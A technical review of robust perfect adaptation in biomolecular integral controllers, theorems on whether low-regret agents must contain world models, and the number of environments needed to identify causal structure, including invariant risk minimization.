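Other one-species designs fail less badly. Suppose that X produces Z at rate θX, that Z represses the production of X, and that an enzyme removes Z at a constant rate μ. If there were always some Z to remove, the steady-state mean of X would be μ/θ. But removal stops whenever Z runs out, so θE[X] = μP, where P is the fraction of time that at least one copy of Z is present. If Z is absent 5% of the time, the mean of X is 5% too low, and a disturbance that changes this fraction also changes the mean.

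Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, proved that this problem is general. They considered controllers that must bring the mean of X to its set value for any controlled network and any values of the other rates, provided the dynamics are stable. Any such controller has at least two species, because one must encode the set value and another must measure the output. One can divide the controller's species into positive, negative and neutral groups, and some reaction must combine a positive and a negative species into a neutral one, so every such controller contains an antithetic pair.

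Requiring exact adaptation only in the mean, rather than in each cell, doesn't weaken the structural conclusion. Aoki and colleagues show that the controllers that work with noise are a strict subset of those that work without it. This is because a controller in the random model must handle harder conditions, including low molecule counts that the deterministic model leaves out, and the mean must still adapt exactly.

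### Dilution and the loss of exactness

A growing cell dilutes its contents, which removes Z₁ and Z₂ at some rate δ per molecule. The equation for their difference becomes

dE[Z₁ − Z₂]/dt = μ − θE[X] − δE[Z₁ − Z₂].

This is a leaky integrator, and in the steady state the mean of X falls short of μ/θ by a fraction δE[Z₁ − Z₂]/μ. A cell that doubles every 30 minutes has δ ≈ 0.023 per minute. If μ is 50 molecules a minute and Z₁ exceeds Z₂ by 100 molecules, the shortfall is 4.6%. A disturbance that requires twice as much Z₁ raises it to 9.2%, so adaptation is no longer exact. Increasing μ and θ tenfold leaves the set value unchanged and cuts the shortfalls to 0.46% and 0.92%. But Briat and colleagues calculate that the energy the controller uses, beyond what constant production of X would need, is proportional to μ, so reducing the error this way takes more energy.

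Some designs can adapt exactly despite dilution. In the deterministic model of the one-species controller, dilution only shifts the set value from μ to μ − δ/α, and adaptation to disturbances in the controlled network remains exact as long as the growth rate is constant. The antithetic controller doesn't keep exact adaptation under dilution, because dilution changes the difference that stores the accumulated error.

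If the tolerance is zero, it again makes little difference whether the cell must adapt to every disturbance in a range or only on average. With a tolerance of a few percent, strong feedback without an integrator may be enough, as it was for the cruise control, and the theorem of Aoki and colleagues no longer applies. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for them.

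### A controller built in bacteria

Aoki and colleagues also built an antithetic controller in *E. coli* from two proteins of another bacterium. SigW switches on certain genes, and RsiW binds SigW and inactivates it. In the circuit, SigW switched on the genes for a regulated protein, AraC, and a fluorescent readout protein. AraC increased the production of RsiW, which closed the loop. SigW and RsiW are both stable, so the leak comes only from dilution. RNA controllers have a larger leak because RNA breaks down quickly. For comparison, the researchers built an open-loop version without the RsiW gene.

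To disturb the cells, the experimenters made them produce an enzyme that breaks down both AraC and the fluorescent protein. Mean fluorescence in the open-loop cells fell by more than 40% in most conditions tested. The closed-loop cells showed virtually no change at several controller settings. This near-perfect adaptation held over a roughly threefold range of output levels. Outside that range an error appeared, but it was always smaller than in the open-loop cells.

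In a second experiment, the controller regulated an enzyme that the cells needed for growth. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the closed-loop cells kept growing at the same rate, while the open-loop cells slowed significantly.

These results match the theory within its practical limits, but they test only a few disturbances, while the theorem's "for every" covers far more. The main experiment used one dose of the enzyme at eight combinations of the two chemicals that set the controller's rates, with three independent replicates of each. The team also reported that the temperature response at higher growth settings had not been characterized. *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation* (Agrawal, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) tested another synthetic integral controller outside living cells, where there is no growth and so no dilution.

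### What the mean leaves free

The pointwise bound ε/p assumes a non-negative loss. The error in a cell's count can be positive or negative, so it can average zero while every cell is wrong. If 90% of cells have no copies of X and 10% have 30, the mean is 3 but no cell has 3 copies. The count itself can't be negative, so a weaker bound still holds. With a mean of 3, at most a tenth of the cells can have 30 copies or more.

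A steady statistical state rules out one way of meeting the condition. Briat and colleagues note that the average over a long time in any single cell then equals the average over the population, so a cell can't stay at zero forever while others make up for it. But the cell may still spend most of its time far from the set value. The mean-square error in a population is

E[(X − μ/θ)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − μ/θ)²,

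and perfect adaptation in the mean removes only the second term.

The controller can make the first term larger. According to *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, the antithetic controller always increases noise compared with an open-loop design that produces the same mean. In Aoki and colleagues' bacteria, the closed-loop cells tended to vary more than the open-loop ones. Briat and colleagues showed in theory that adding direct negative feedback from the output reduces the variability, and Frei and colleagues later confirmed this by experiment.

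Because of this extra noise, a cell that only had to keep its mean-square error low on average might do better without an integrator. Suppose the set value is 100 copies and an open-loop cell has a variance equal to its mean. Its mean-square error is 100 without a disturbance, and a disturbance that lowers the mean by 40% raises the error to 60 + 40² = 1,660. Suppose the antithetic controller keeps the mean at 100 in both situations but has a variance of 150. If the disturbance is present with probability p, the open-loop cell has an average error of 100 + 1,560p, which is less than 150 when p is below about 3%. If the set value is 3 copies and the proportions are the same, the open-loop cell has the smaller error even if the disturbance is always present (3.24 against 4.5).

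## Does low average regret still force a world model?

A cell's controller regulates one output, but a general agent pursues many goals. A success condition for such an agent can apply to each goal separately or to the average over goals. Richens and colleagues apply it to each. Their theorem assumes that, on every goal of depth at most n (one with at most n successive sub-goals), the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. It also assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, states that the agent can observe, and some route from every state to every other. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of

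|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that a robot's attempt to lift a box succeeds with probability P. Its goal is to press one of two buttons and then try to lift the box 50 times. If it presses the first button, it must succeed at most k times, and if it presses the second, it must succeed more than k times. The robot has to commit itself before the first attempt. (In the general proof, two ordinary actions replace the buttons.)

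With P = 0.7, the median number of successes is 35. A robot that always makes the better bet therefore presses the second button when k is below 35 and the first button when k is 35 or more. Anyone who knows which button it presses for each k can estimate P as 35/50 from the point where it switches, without watching it lift anything. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the box and trying to lift it and one for the result, so 50 attempts plus the button press make a goal of depth 101.

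A robot with a positive δ can switch only slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.1, it may press the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least 90% of the other's, which means at least 47%. For long goals, the two chances are this close only when k is near the median.

### Rare outcomes

The size of the error relative to P depends strongly on how common the transition is. This table assumes a failure rate of zero.

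| Transition probability P | Error bound at depth 101 | Bound as a share of P | Depth at which the bound falls to half of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 14% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | 73 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% | 793 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% | 7,993 |

The bound is loose for common transitions because the median always lies within one success of the mean. So with 50 attempts and no failures, the estimate is never off by more than 0.02.

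For the rarest transition, the bets themselves contain too little information. When P is 0.001, all 50 attempts fail 95% of the time, so "at most k" is the better bet for every k, even k = 0. The same is true for any P from zero to about 1.4%, so the procedure estimates all of these probabilities as zero. An optimal agent's bets distinguish P = 0.001 from an impossible outcome only when the goal requires at least 693 attempts, or a depth of 1,387. This is why, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent whose goals have a limited length need not learn every rare transition.

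Rarity matters here only for the outcomes of actions. Rarely visited states cause no difficulty for the theorem, because a goal can require the agent to reach any state and the failure bound covers that goal too.

The condition also allows very poor agents, as long as they have some chance of success on every achievable goal. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one has δ = 0.9, which multiplies the error bound by about 3.2. At a depth of 1,001, its policy still determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.07. But if the agent has no chance of success on even one achievable goal, δ is 1 and the bound is infinite, however well it does on the others.

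### Agents that fail some goals completely

Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 different states. Each agent learned a model from a sequence of 500 to 10,000 random actions, then planned with that model. They trained 10 agents on different sequences of each length. A second procedure, without access to the agents' models, estimated the transition probabilities from their choices on slightly simpler bets.

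At every depth and every length of experience, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers instead measured the mean regret over the goals they used. For each agent, they found the greatest depth at which mean regret stayed within 4%. The mean error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the worst-case bound does.

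The table gives the mean error over all transitions for some of the settings.

| Depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

These errors are less impressive than they look because most of the probabilities are also small. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Predicting zero for every transition would therefore give a mean error of 0.05. The models recovered from agents with 3,000 or fewer steps of experience had larger errors than this at every depth. The best recovered model had an error of 0.031, about 40% lower than 0.05.

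Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely reduced the error for the most experienced agents, while 20 times as much experience reduced it about fivefold. This suggests that the error came mainly from inaccuracies in the agents' own models, since errors in estimated probabilities usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

The experiment also leaves open whether low average regret forces an agent to have a model, because these agents had one by design. It shows that researchers can recover such a model from behaviour even when the worst-case condition fails. Showing that a model is necessary requires a proof that starts from low average regret.

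### Regret as a price for wrong bets

Nayebi gives such a proof, which also allows the agent to choose at random. It begins with a single bet between two incompatible results, one of which must happen. Let the margin m be the distance between the probability of either result and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its normalized regret is then

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

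For example, if the better bet wins 75% of the time, m is 0.25 and the regret is two thirds of w. An agent that chooses the worse bet 30% of the time then wins 60% of its bets, compared with 75% for the best agent, so its regret is 0.2. If the better bet wins only 51% of the time, even an agent that always chooses the worse one has a regret of about 0.04. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can choose wrongly when one bet is clearly better, but hardly limits it when the two bets are almost equally likely to win.

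The main theorem for fully observed environments applies this to the bets about "at most k" and "more than k" successes. Suppose each goal requires N attempts, and the mean regret over all the bets is at most δ̄. One can pick any margin γ between 0 and 0.5 to separate close bets from clear-cut ones. The mean error of the recovered model is then at most

√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √N + δ̄(1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

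plus a term of order 1/N.

The first part comes from the close bets, where the agent may choose either way. These bets all have k near the median, and their share shrinks as N grows. The second part comes from clear-cut bets, where a wrong choice adds regret. With γ = 0.25, a mean regret of 0.01 and 10,000 attempts, the two parts are 0.017 and 0.015. The formula doesn't include the number of goals, but it still bounds only the mean error over transitions.

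The mean regret weights all test goals equally, which helps with rarely visited states because they count as much as common ones. But training usually reduces a different average, in which tasks count in proportion to how often they occur. Few users would ask an agent to try something 50 times and succeed at most 12 times, so low average regret on ordinary tasks puts no useful limit on the agent's regret on the test goals.

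### An agent that does well without a model

Even with uniform weights, an agent can have low average regret without any knowledge of its environment. Consider an agent that always bets on "at most k" and then acts at random until it has completed the attempts. (Random movement is enough, because the goals have no deadline.)

For a transition of probability P, this agent makes the worse bet when k is below the median number of successes, which is about PN. For long goals, it is therefore wrong on about a fraction P of the thresholds. The average of P over all next states is one divided by the number of states, so the agent's mean regret is at most about 5% in an environment with 20 states and about 0.1% in one with 1,000.

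This example doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorem, because the model recovered from the agent's bets assigns zero probability to every transition and its mean error, like the agent's mean regret, is about one divided by the number of states. But the example shows how low average regret has to be to force a world model. With 1,000 states, a mean regret of 1% is ten times that of an agent that makes the same bet every time.

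Richens and colleagues' condition excludes this agent. If some action always leads to the same state, a bet that it will never do so in N attempts is certain to lose. The agent's regret on that goal is 1, so it fails the condition for any δ below 1. Under the uniform average, however, its correct bets on the many outcomes that seldom or never occur make up for its failures on the few common ones.

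### How much of the evaluation is clear-cut?

For environments that the agent can observe only in part, Nayebi uses a more general kind of bet. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and the agent bets on whether carrying out the actions will produce one of those results. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution over tests and over the histories that precede them. If the mean regret is δ̄, and tests with a margin of at least γ have total probability q, then the average probability of a wrong bet on those tests is at most

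δ̄(1 + 2γ) / (4γq).

This is the pointwise bound from the beginning of the report, applied to a group of tests and adjusted for the loss from a wrong bet. With a mean regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, the agent makes the wrong bet on the clear-cut tests at most 3% of the time if they make up half of the evaluation. If they make up 0.1% of it, the bound is 15, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

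The same calculation applies to any group of clear-cut tests, such as those about one rare hazard. At these values, the bound is useless for any group weighing 1.5% or less. An agent can bet wrongly on every test in a group weighing 0.1% and still meet the tolerance.

Having many clear-cut tests isn't sufficient either, because the correct bet might nearly always be the same. Nayebi therefore also requires a minimum probability that the right answer is clearly yes and a minimum probability that it is clearly no. With 1,000 states, "more than k" is the better bet in only about 0.1% of the diagnostic goals, so the agent that always bets on "at most k" rarely chooses wrongly. The uniform average therefore barely tests whether an agent can recognize the exceptions.

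Even perfect bets reveal only which result is more likely. Nayebi proves this with an environment that settles permanently into one of two visible conditions but looks the same at first in either case. The best bet on every test is the same whether the first condition has probability 0.6 or 0.99. An agent can therefore have zero regret without distinguishing a condition that is only somewhat more likely from one that is nearly certain.

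An evaluator can recover the size of the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the test and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the evaluator uses K evenly spaced lotteries and the mean regret is δ̄, the mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With 10 lotteries and a mean regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

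Rare events are again a problem. The lottery with the lowest odds of the 10 wins 5% of the time, so an optimal agent prefers every lottery to a bet on an event of probability 0.001, just as it would if the event were impossible. Distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from zero requires more than 500 lotteries.

### What an agent must remember

When an agent can't see the full state of its environment, it may have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose a robot saw at the start of its route whether a door was locked, and is now in a corridor where it can't see the door. The door will open with probability 0.95 if it was unlocked and 0.05 if it was locked. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether the door will open.

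Suppose the robot has probability b of betting that the door will open. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − b in the first case and b in the second, so its average probability of betting wrongly is one half for any b. The margin is 0.45 in both cases, so the robot's regret averages 0.47.

Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this. Take pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and let q be the probability that, for a randomly chosen pair and test, the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories even though they require opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. The agent's mean regret is then at least 2γq/(1 + 2γ), so low regret limits how often the agent's memory can fail to distinguish histories that require opposite bets.

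Low average regret doesn't prevent an agent from forgetting things that rarely matter. If questions about the door make up 0.1% of the evaluation, forgetting whether it was locked adds less than 0.0005 to the robot's mean regret. With a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem rules out this lapse only if such questions make up more than about 2.1% of the evaluation. Nayebi derives a similar result for tests that fall into separate blocks, such as different skills. The bound for each block is divided by the block's share of the tests, so a skill with a 1% share has a bound 100 times as loose as it would if it were the only skill tested.

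Nayebi shows that two agents with no unnecessary memory must draw the same distinctions between histories, up to a relabelling, but only in the limit where the mean regret approaches zero and the weights no longer matter. Even in that limit, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that the goals never test.

In all of these results, the agent receives a description of its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own trajectory, so any information about the task or the world has to be in their memory.

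### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that may choose their actions at random. The failure bound must still hold for every goal in the set and from every starting state.

The bound must also be below one half. On a bet between "at most k" and "more than k" successes, an agent that tosses a coin wins half the time in any environment. Since no agent's success rate can exceed one, the coin tosser's failure rate is at most one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment. If δ is less than one half, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the margin is large enough. One can then find roughly the value of k at which its preference switches.

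The resulting error bound also falls as one over the square root of the number of attempts, but it is larger than the bound for an agent that doesn't randomize. With δ = 0.2, 50 attempts and a transition probability P of 0.5, it is 0.13 rather than 0.08. When P is 0.001, the new bound is 0.039, or 39 times P, because part of it doesn't shrink as P does.

The worst-case and average-case conditions rank the coin tosser and the agent that always bets on "at most k" in opposite orders, though neither agent knows anything about the environment. On long goals in an environment with 1,000 states, the coin tosser's mean regret is just under 0.5 and the other agent's is about 0.001. But the coin tosser's regret never exceeds 0.5, while the other agent fails completely on some goals.

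Cifuentes proves the same bound for environments that the agent can only partly observe. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which every state looks the same. The bound still holds because the goals refer to the true states, even if the agent can't see them. After the first action, moving at random is as good as any other strategy, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It only needs to get the initial bet right, and that depends on the true transition probability.

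Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. It also doesn't carry over to goals about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing anything about the transitions between states. How much one could recover about the transitions in less extreme cases remains open. Nayebi's tests refer to observations, so they constrain what the agent can predict about its future observations, but not the hidden states behind them.

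A further theorem by Cifuentes greatly reduces the number of goals that the agent must be good at. Each of these goals offers only two alternatives, such as one successful attempt or 20 failures in a row. For agents that don't randomize, the error falls roughly as 1/N (strictly, log N/N), where N is the number of attempts. This is faster than in the original bound, but these goals need even more attempts to reveal rare outcomes. For a transition of probability 0.001, an optimal agent prefers to bet on a run of failures over a single success until the run is about 6,900 attempts long.

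## How many training environments does it take to identify causes?

Richens and Everitt keep the goal fixed and vary the environment, whereas the theorems about goals do the reverse. Their agent's regret must be at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as "set it to 1" or "add 2", and a mixture applies several such rules with given probabilities. If the agent meets this condition, one can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and how strongly.

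Developers can train on only a finite set of environments, not on every mixture. These environments are data distributions that share some causal mechanisms and differ in others, and developers often pool all the data into one sample.

### How a decision reveals a cause

This example adapts one from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). A forecaster guesses each day whether a river will be high or low, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The river is low with probability 0.7 when an upstream gate is closed and 0.1 when the gate is open.

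Suppose someone holds the gate closed on a fraction q of days and forces the river high on the rest. The forecaster knows q but not which kind of day it is. The river is low on 0.7q of days, so "low" is the better guess when 0.7q is above 0.5, or q is above 5/7. Anyone who sees where an optimal forecaster switches can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to recover the 0.7. If the gate is instead held open on a fraction q of days and the river is forced low on the rest, the switch comes at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.9 for a high river. That probability is only 0.3 when the gate is closed, so the gate affects the river.

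The general proof starts with the variables closest to the utility and works back to their causes. It assumes the evaluator knows the utility function and the list of variables. The recovered model also includes hidden variables if they influence the utility.

With a regret of up to 0.05, the forecaster can switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, so the estimate lies between 0.667 and 0.737. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ. If opening the gate lowered the probability of a low river only from 0.70 to 0.66, the ranges of possible estimates with the gate open and closed would overlap. Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out a connection when the ranges overlap, so it can miss weak causes but never adds a false one.

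A bound on the average regret over mixtures determines the probability less precisely than the same bound on the worst-case regret. Suppose q is uniform between 0 and 1 and the forecaster switches once, at a distance s from the right point. The mean regret is then 0.7s². A mean regret of 0.05 allows s to be 0.27, which is compatible with any probability from 0.51 to 1. Matching the precision of the worst-case bound requires a mean regret of about 0.0009. The precision also depends on how the average weights the mixtures. If all the weight is on q = 1, the forecaster can always guess "low" with zero regret, which shows only that a low river is at least as likely as a high one.

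A finite set of mixtures gives only an interval for the probability, even when the agent is perfect. With q at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the forecaster switches between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, so the probability is between 0.625 and 0.714. A hundred evenly spaced mixtures narrow this to between 0.694 and 0.704. Two environments are enough here to establish that the gate matters at all, because the optimal guess is "low" with the gate closed and "high" with it open.

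### What "almost all" leaves out

If probabilities and utilities were chosen at random, the chance of getting one of the theorem's finely tuned exceptions would be zero. In Richens and Everitt's example, X determines the variance of Y but doesn't affect its mean, and the utility is the decision plus Y, so an optimal agent can ignore X.

A result that holds for "almost all" tasks can still fail for the ones people choose, because people don't choose tasks at random. For example, they may choose a utility that is linear in the outcome, which ignores the outcome's spread. A positive regret bound adds more exceptions, because a variable that barely affects expected utility becomes as hard to detect as one that doesn't affect it.

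Another restriction is that the agent's decision must not influence any part of the environment that affects its utility. This covers classification and forecasting but excludes most control and reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world. The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because it also applies to agents that succeed without this information, since they could ignore it if they had it.

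Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes/no decision and two hidden yes/no variables, one of which could influence the other. Their simulated agents made the optimal decision, except when both decisions met the regret bound, in which case they chose at random. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the procedure still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction.

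This is encouraging about how much error the procedure can tolerate, but the simulated environment has only two variables. The simulation also did not test whether training would produce an agent that meets the bound after every shift.

### Decisions that change the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction on decisions. In its sprinkler example, which the original theorem excluded, an AI agent decides each day whether to water a lawn. The agent's utility depends on how wet the grass is and how much water it uses. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

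The extension depends on assumptions listed in their workshop paper. The agent must be exactly optimal under all mixtures of local interventions. The evaluator must already know what the agent observes, which variables its decision directly affects, what else causes those variables, and with what probabilities. No single decision can be best in every state. Ceriscioli and Mohan described the case of agents with some regret as work in progress. The running time can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes/no variables, one factor in the worst-case running time is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

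They also apply the method to tasks that unfold over time, by treating two consecutive time steps as one diagram. This works if the environment's rules never change. If they do change, the result depends on which steps are chosen. For example, on two consecutive days in the rainy season, the soil is already saturated, so the method would find that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, which is correct for those days but wrong for the dry season. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, makes the general point that what one can recover depends on the combination of task, agent and prior knowledge.

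### What a single distribution can't settle

Suppose a disease and a symptom are each present in half of all patients, and they agree (both present or both absent) in 90% of cases. The joint distribution is the same whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease, so even unlimited data from it can't distinguish the two. But if someone induces the symptom in every patient, the disease rate stays at 50% if the disease causes the symptom and rises to 90% if the symptom causes the disease. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem, which can't be solved from the joint distribution alone without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the shifted environment can help, because it may show whether a change in one variable affects the other.

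In the mid-2000s, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to identify the causal relations among N variables. They assumed unlimited data from each experiment and no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias. If each experiment randomizes at most one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when N is above 2, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If an experiment can randomize many variables at once, about log₂N + 1 are enough.

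Randomizing several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, with each of three experiments randomizing the variables that have a 1 in a given position. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one position, so some experiment randomizes one variable of the pair but not the other, which reveals the direction of any direct effect between them. A fourth data set, with nothing randomized, shows which pairs are connected. For 1,024 variables, this method takes 11 experiments, including the one with nothing randomized, instead of 1,023.

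These numbers apply when experimenters choose the interventions and measure every variable. Training environments usually arise by accident, and nobody records what changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how ambiguous such a change can be. A fair coin might start landing heads 75% of the time because someone turns half of the tails into heads, or because someone turns all tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. If the coin had landed heads 90% of the time, the first change would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

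### Looking for what stays the same

One response is to give up on recovering the whole causal graph and look only for the causes of the target, the quantity to be predicted. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed such a method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It assumes that the data are already divided into environments, which may alter other variables but not how the target depends on its direct causes.

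Suppose the target is a region's crop yield, and the candidate causes are rainfall and the local crop price. The method tests whether each subset of the candidates has the same relation to yield in all regions. It then selects only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If rainfall differs between regions, the empty subset fails because average yields differ. If prices respond to harvests differently in each region, the subsets containing price also fail. Only rainfall by itself passes, so the method selects rainfall.

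At a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, every variable the method identifies is a real cause, but it may identify none. If all regions had the same rainfall, the empty subset could pass, in which case the method would not identify rainfall as a cause. With only one environment, every subset passes, so the method never identifies any causes.

This approach needs a list of candidate variables, which a photograph doesn't supply. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski use the example of a classifier that learns to associate astronauts with a space background. A cow pictured against that background is still a cow. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label can change from one environment to another.

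Martin Arjovsky and co-authors designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such problems in 2019. The system learns a representation, meaning features computed from the input, and a classifier that uses those features. Training minimizes the total loss over the environments, with the constraint that the same classifier must be optimal for the representation in every environment. Relying on a background that indicates an astronaut with 90% probability in one environment and 70% in another violates the constraint, because the optimal classifier differs between the two environments. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty on how much rescaling the model's output could reduce each environment's loss.

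### Counting the environments

A spurious feature can escape detection if its relation to the label happens to be stable across the training environments. Such coincidences are easy to find among combinations of spurious features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated how many environments are needed to rule them out in a simple model.

Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability. In environment e, the d spurious features equal the label times a vector μ_e, plus independent noise, with variance 1 for simplicity. A combination of these features with weights β averages β·μ_e when the label is +1 and −β·μ_e when it is −1. A given value of the combination implies the same odds for the label in every environment exactly when β·μ_e is the same for every e. IRM can't distinguish such a combination from a genuinely stable feature, and using it lowers the training loss.

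Requiring β·μ_e to be equal across E environments gives E − 1 linear equations in the d weights. With E ≤ d there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a non-zero solution always exists. With E = d + 1 there are d equations, and only β = 0 satisfies them all unless the μ_e are specially arranged.

Here is the calculation for three spurious features.

| Environment | μ_e | β·μ_e for β = (1, 1, 0) | β·μ_e for β = (2, 2, 1) |
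|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |

With environments 1 and 2, the only condition is that the first two weights are equal, so the third can take any value and (1, 1, 0) works. Adding environment 3 rules out (1, 1, 0) but leaves (2, 2, 1) and its multiples. With all four environments, every weight must be zero.

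The combination (2, 2, 1) predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time in each of the first three environments and 84% of the time in environment 4. In a new environment with μ = (−2, −1, 0), where the features' relationship to the label is reversed, it would be correct only 2.3% of the time.

The condition on the arrangement of the μ_e matters because an extra environment helps only if its μ differs from the others in a new direction. Suppose that the fourth environment had μ = (4/3, 4/3, 2/3), the average of the first three. Then β·μ would again be 6 for the weights (2, 2, 1), and the extra environment would rule out nothing. A model with 1,000 spurious features needs at least 1,001 environments that differ in this way.

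### Fewer environments, and worse failures

Ma, Risteski and colleagues (2021) call this requirement prohibitively large, so they use more of the information in each environment. The argument above compares only averages. If the variances and correlations of the spurious features also change between environments, one can discard every combination of features whose variance, given the label, differs between environments.

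The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d, the number of spurious features. Suppose the covariance matrices of the spurious features in two environments differ by a non-singular matrix. Then any space of feature combinations whose covariances all match across the two environments has at most d/2 dimensions. Each new pair of environments therefore at least halves the dimension of the remaining space, so ten pairs can eliminate 1,000 spurious features.

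Using fewer environments requires added assumptions. The spurious features must vary in spread as well as in mean, and in sufficiently unrelated ways. The stable features must have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment, which is a much stronger requirement than predicting the label equally well. If astronauts appear larger in one set of photographs than in another, matching distributions could discard a feature that is good evidence for the label.

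These results cover only linear combinations. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data are close enough to the training data. They describe a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs typical of the training environments and the spurious ones everywhere else. Its training loss is close to that of the ideal invariant predictor, and it almost satisfies IRM's constraint, because training evaluates the constraint only on inputs from those environments. This is again a problem of missing support, now at the level of environments, so an invariance that holds across every training environment may not hold in a new one.

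According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), IRMv1 can also miss natural invariances even on very simple problems closely modelled on those that motivated it, and can generalize worse than ordinary average-loss training. These failures can occur even when each environment's distribution is known exactly, and finite samples make them worse. Suppose that a feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 82% in another. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 3,200 examples from each environment. With 100 examples from each, a feature that agrees with the label equally often in both environments will often appear to differ by 6 points or more.

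### Comparisons with average-loss training

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports an early comparison on four problems designed so that spurious features mislead. Two are small synthetic tasks, and two are versions of coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a good guide to the label during training but a bad one at test time. The table shows the training loss, then the loss on the test environment, and lower is better. The oracle is a reference model that performs about equally well on both.

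| Method | Synthetic regression | Synthetic classification | Coloured digits, version a | Coloured digits, version b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.16 → 1.37 | 0.24 → 1.16 | 0.36 → 1.44 | 0.13 → 0.73 |
| IRMv1, PM optimizer | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| IRMv1, ALM optimizer | 0.23 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.17 → 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, ALM optimizer | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
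| Oracle | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.24 |

Average-loss training has the lowest training loss on every task and the highest test loss. MRI-v1, the variant that *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) introduces, comes close to the oracle.

A classifier that gives both labels a 50% chance on every input has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. IRMv1 with one optimizer has this loss, so it appears to have learned to make the same prediction for every input, which satisfies the invariance constraint when the labels are balanced. It still beats average-loss training at test time, but mainly because colour misleads the classifier trained on average loss so badly.

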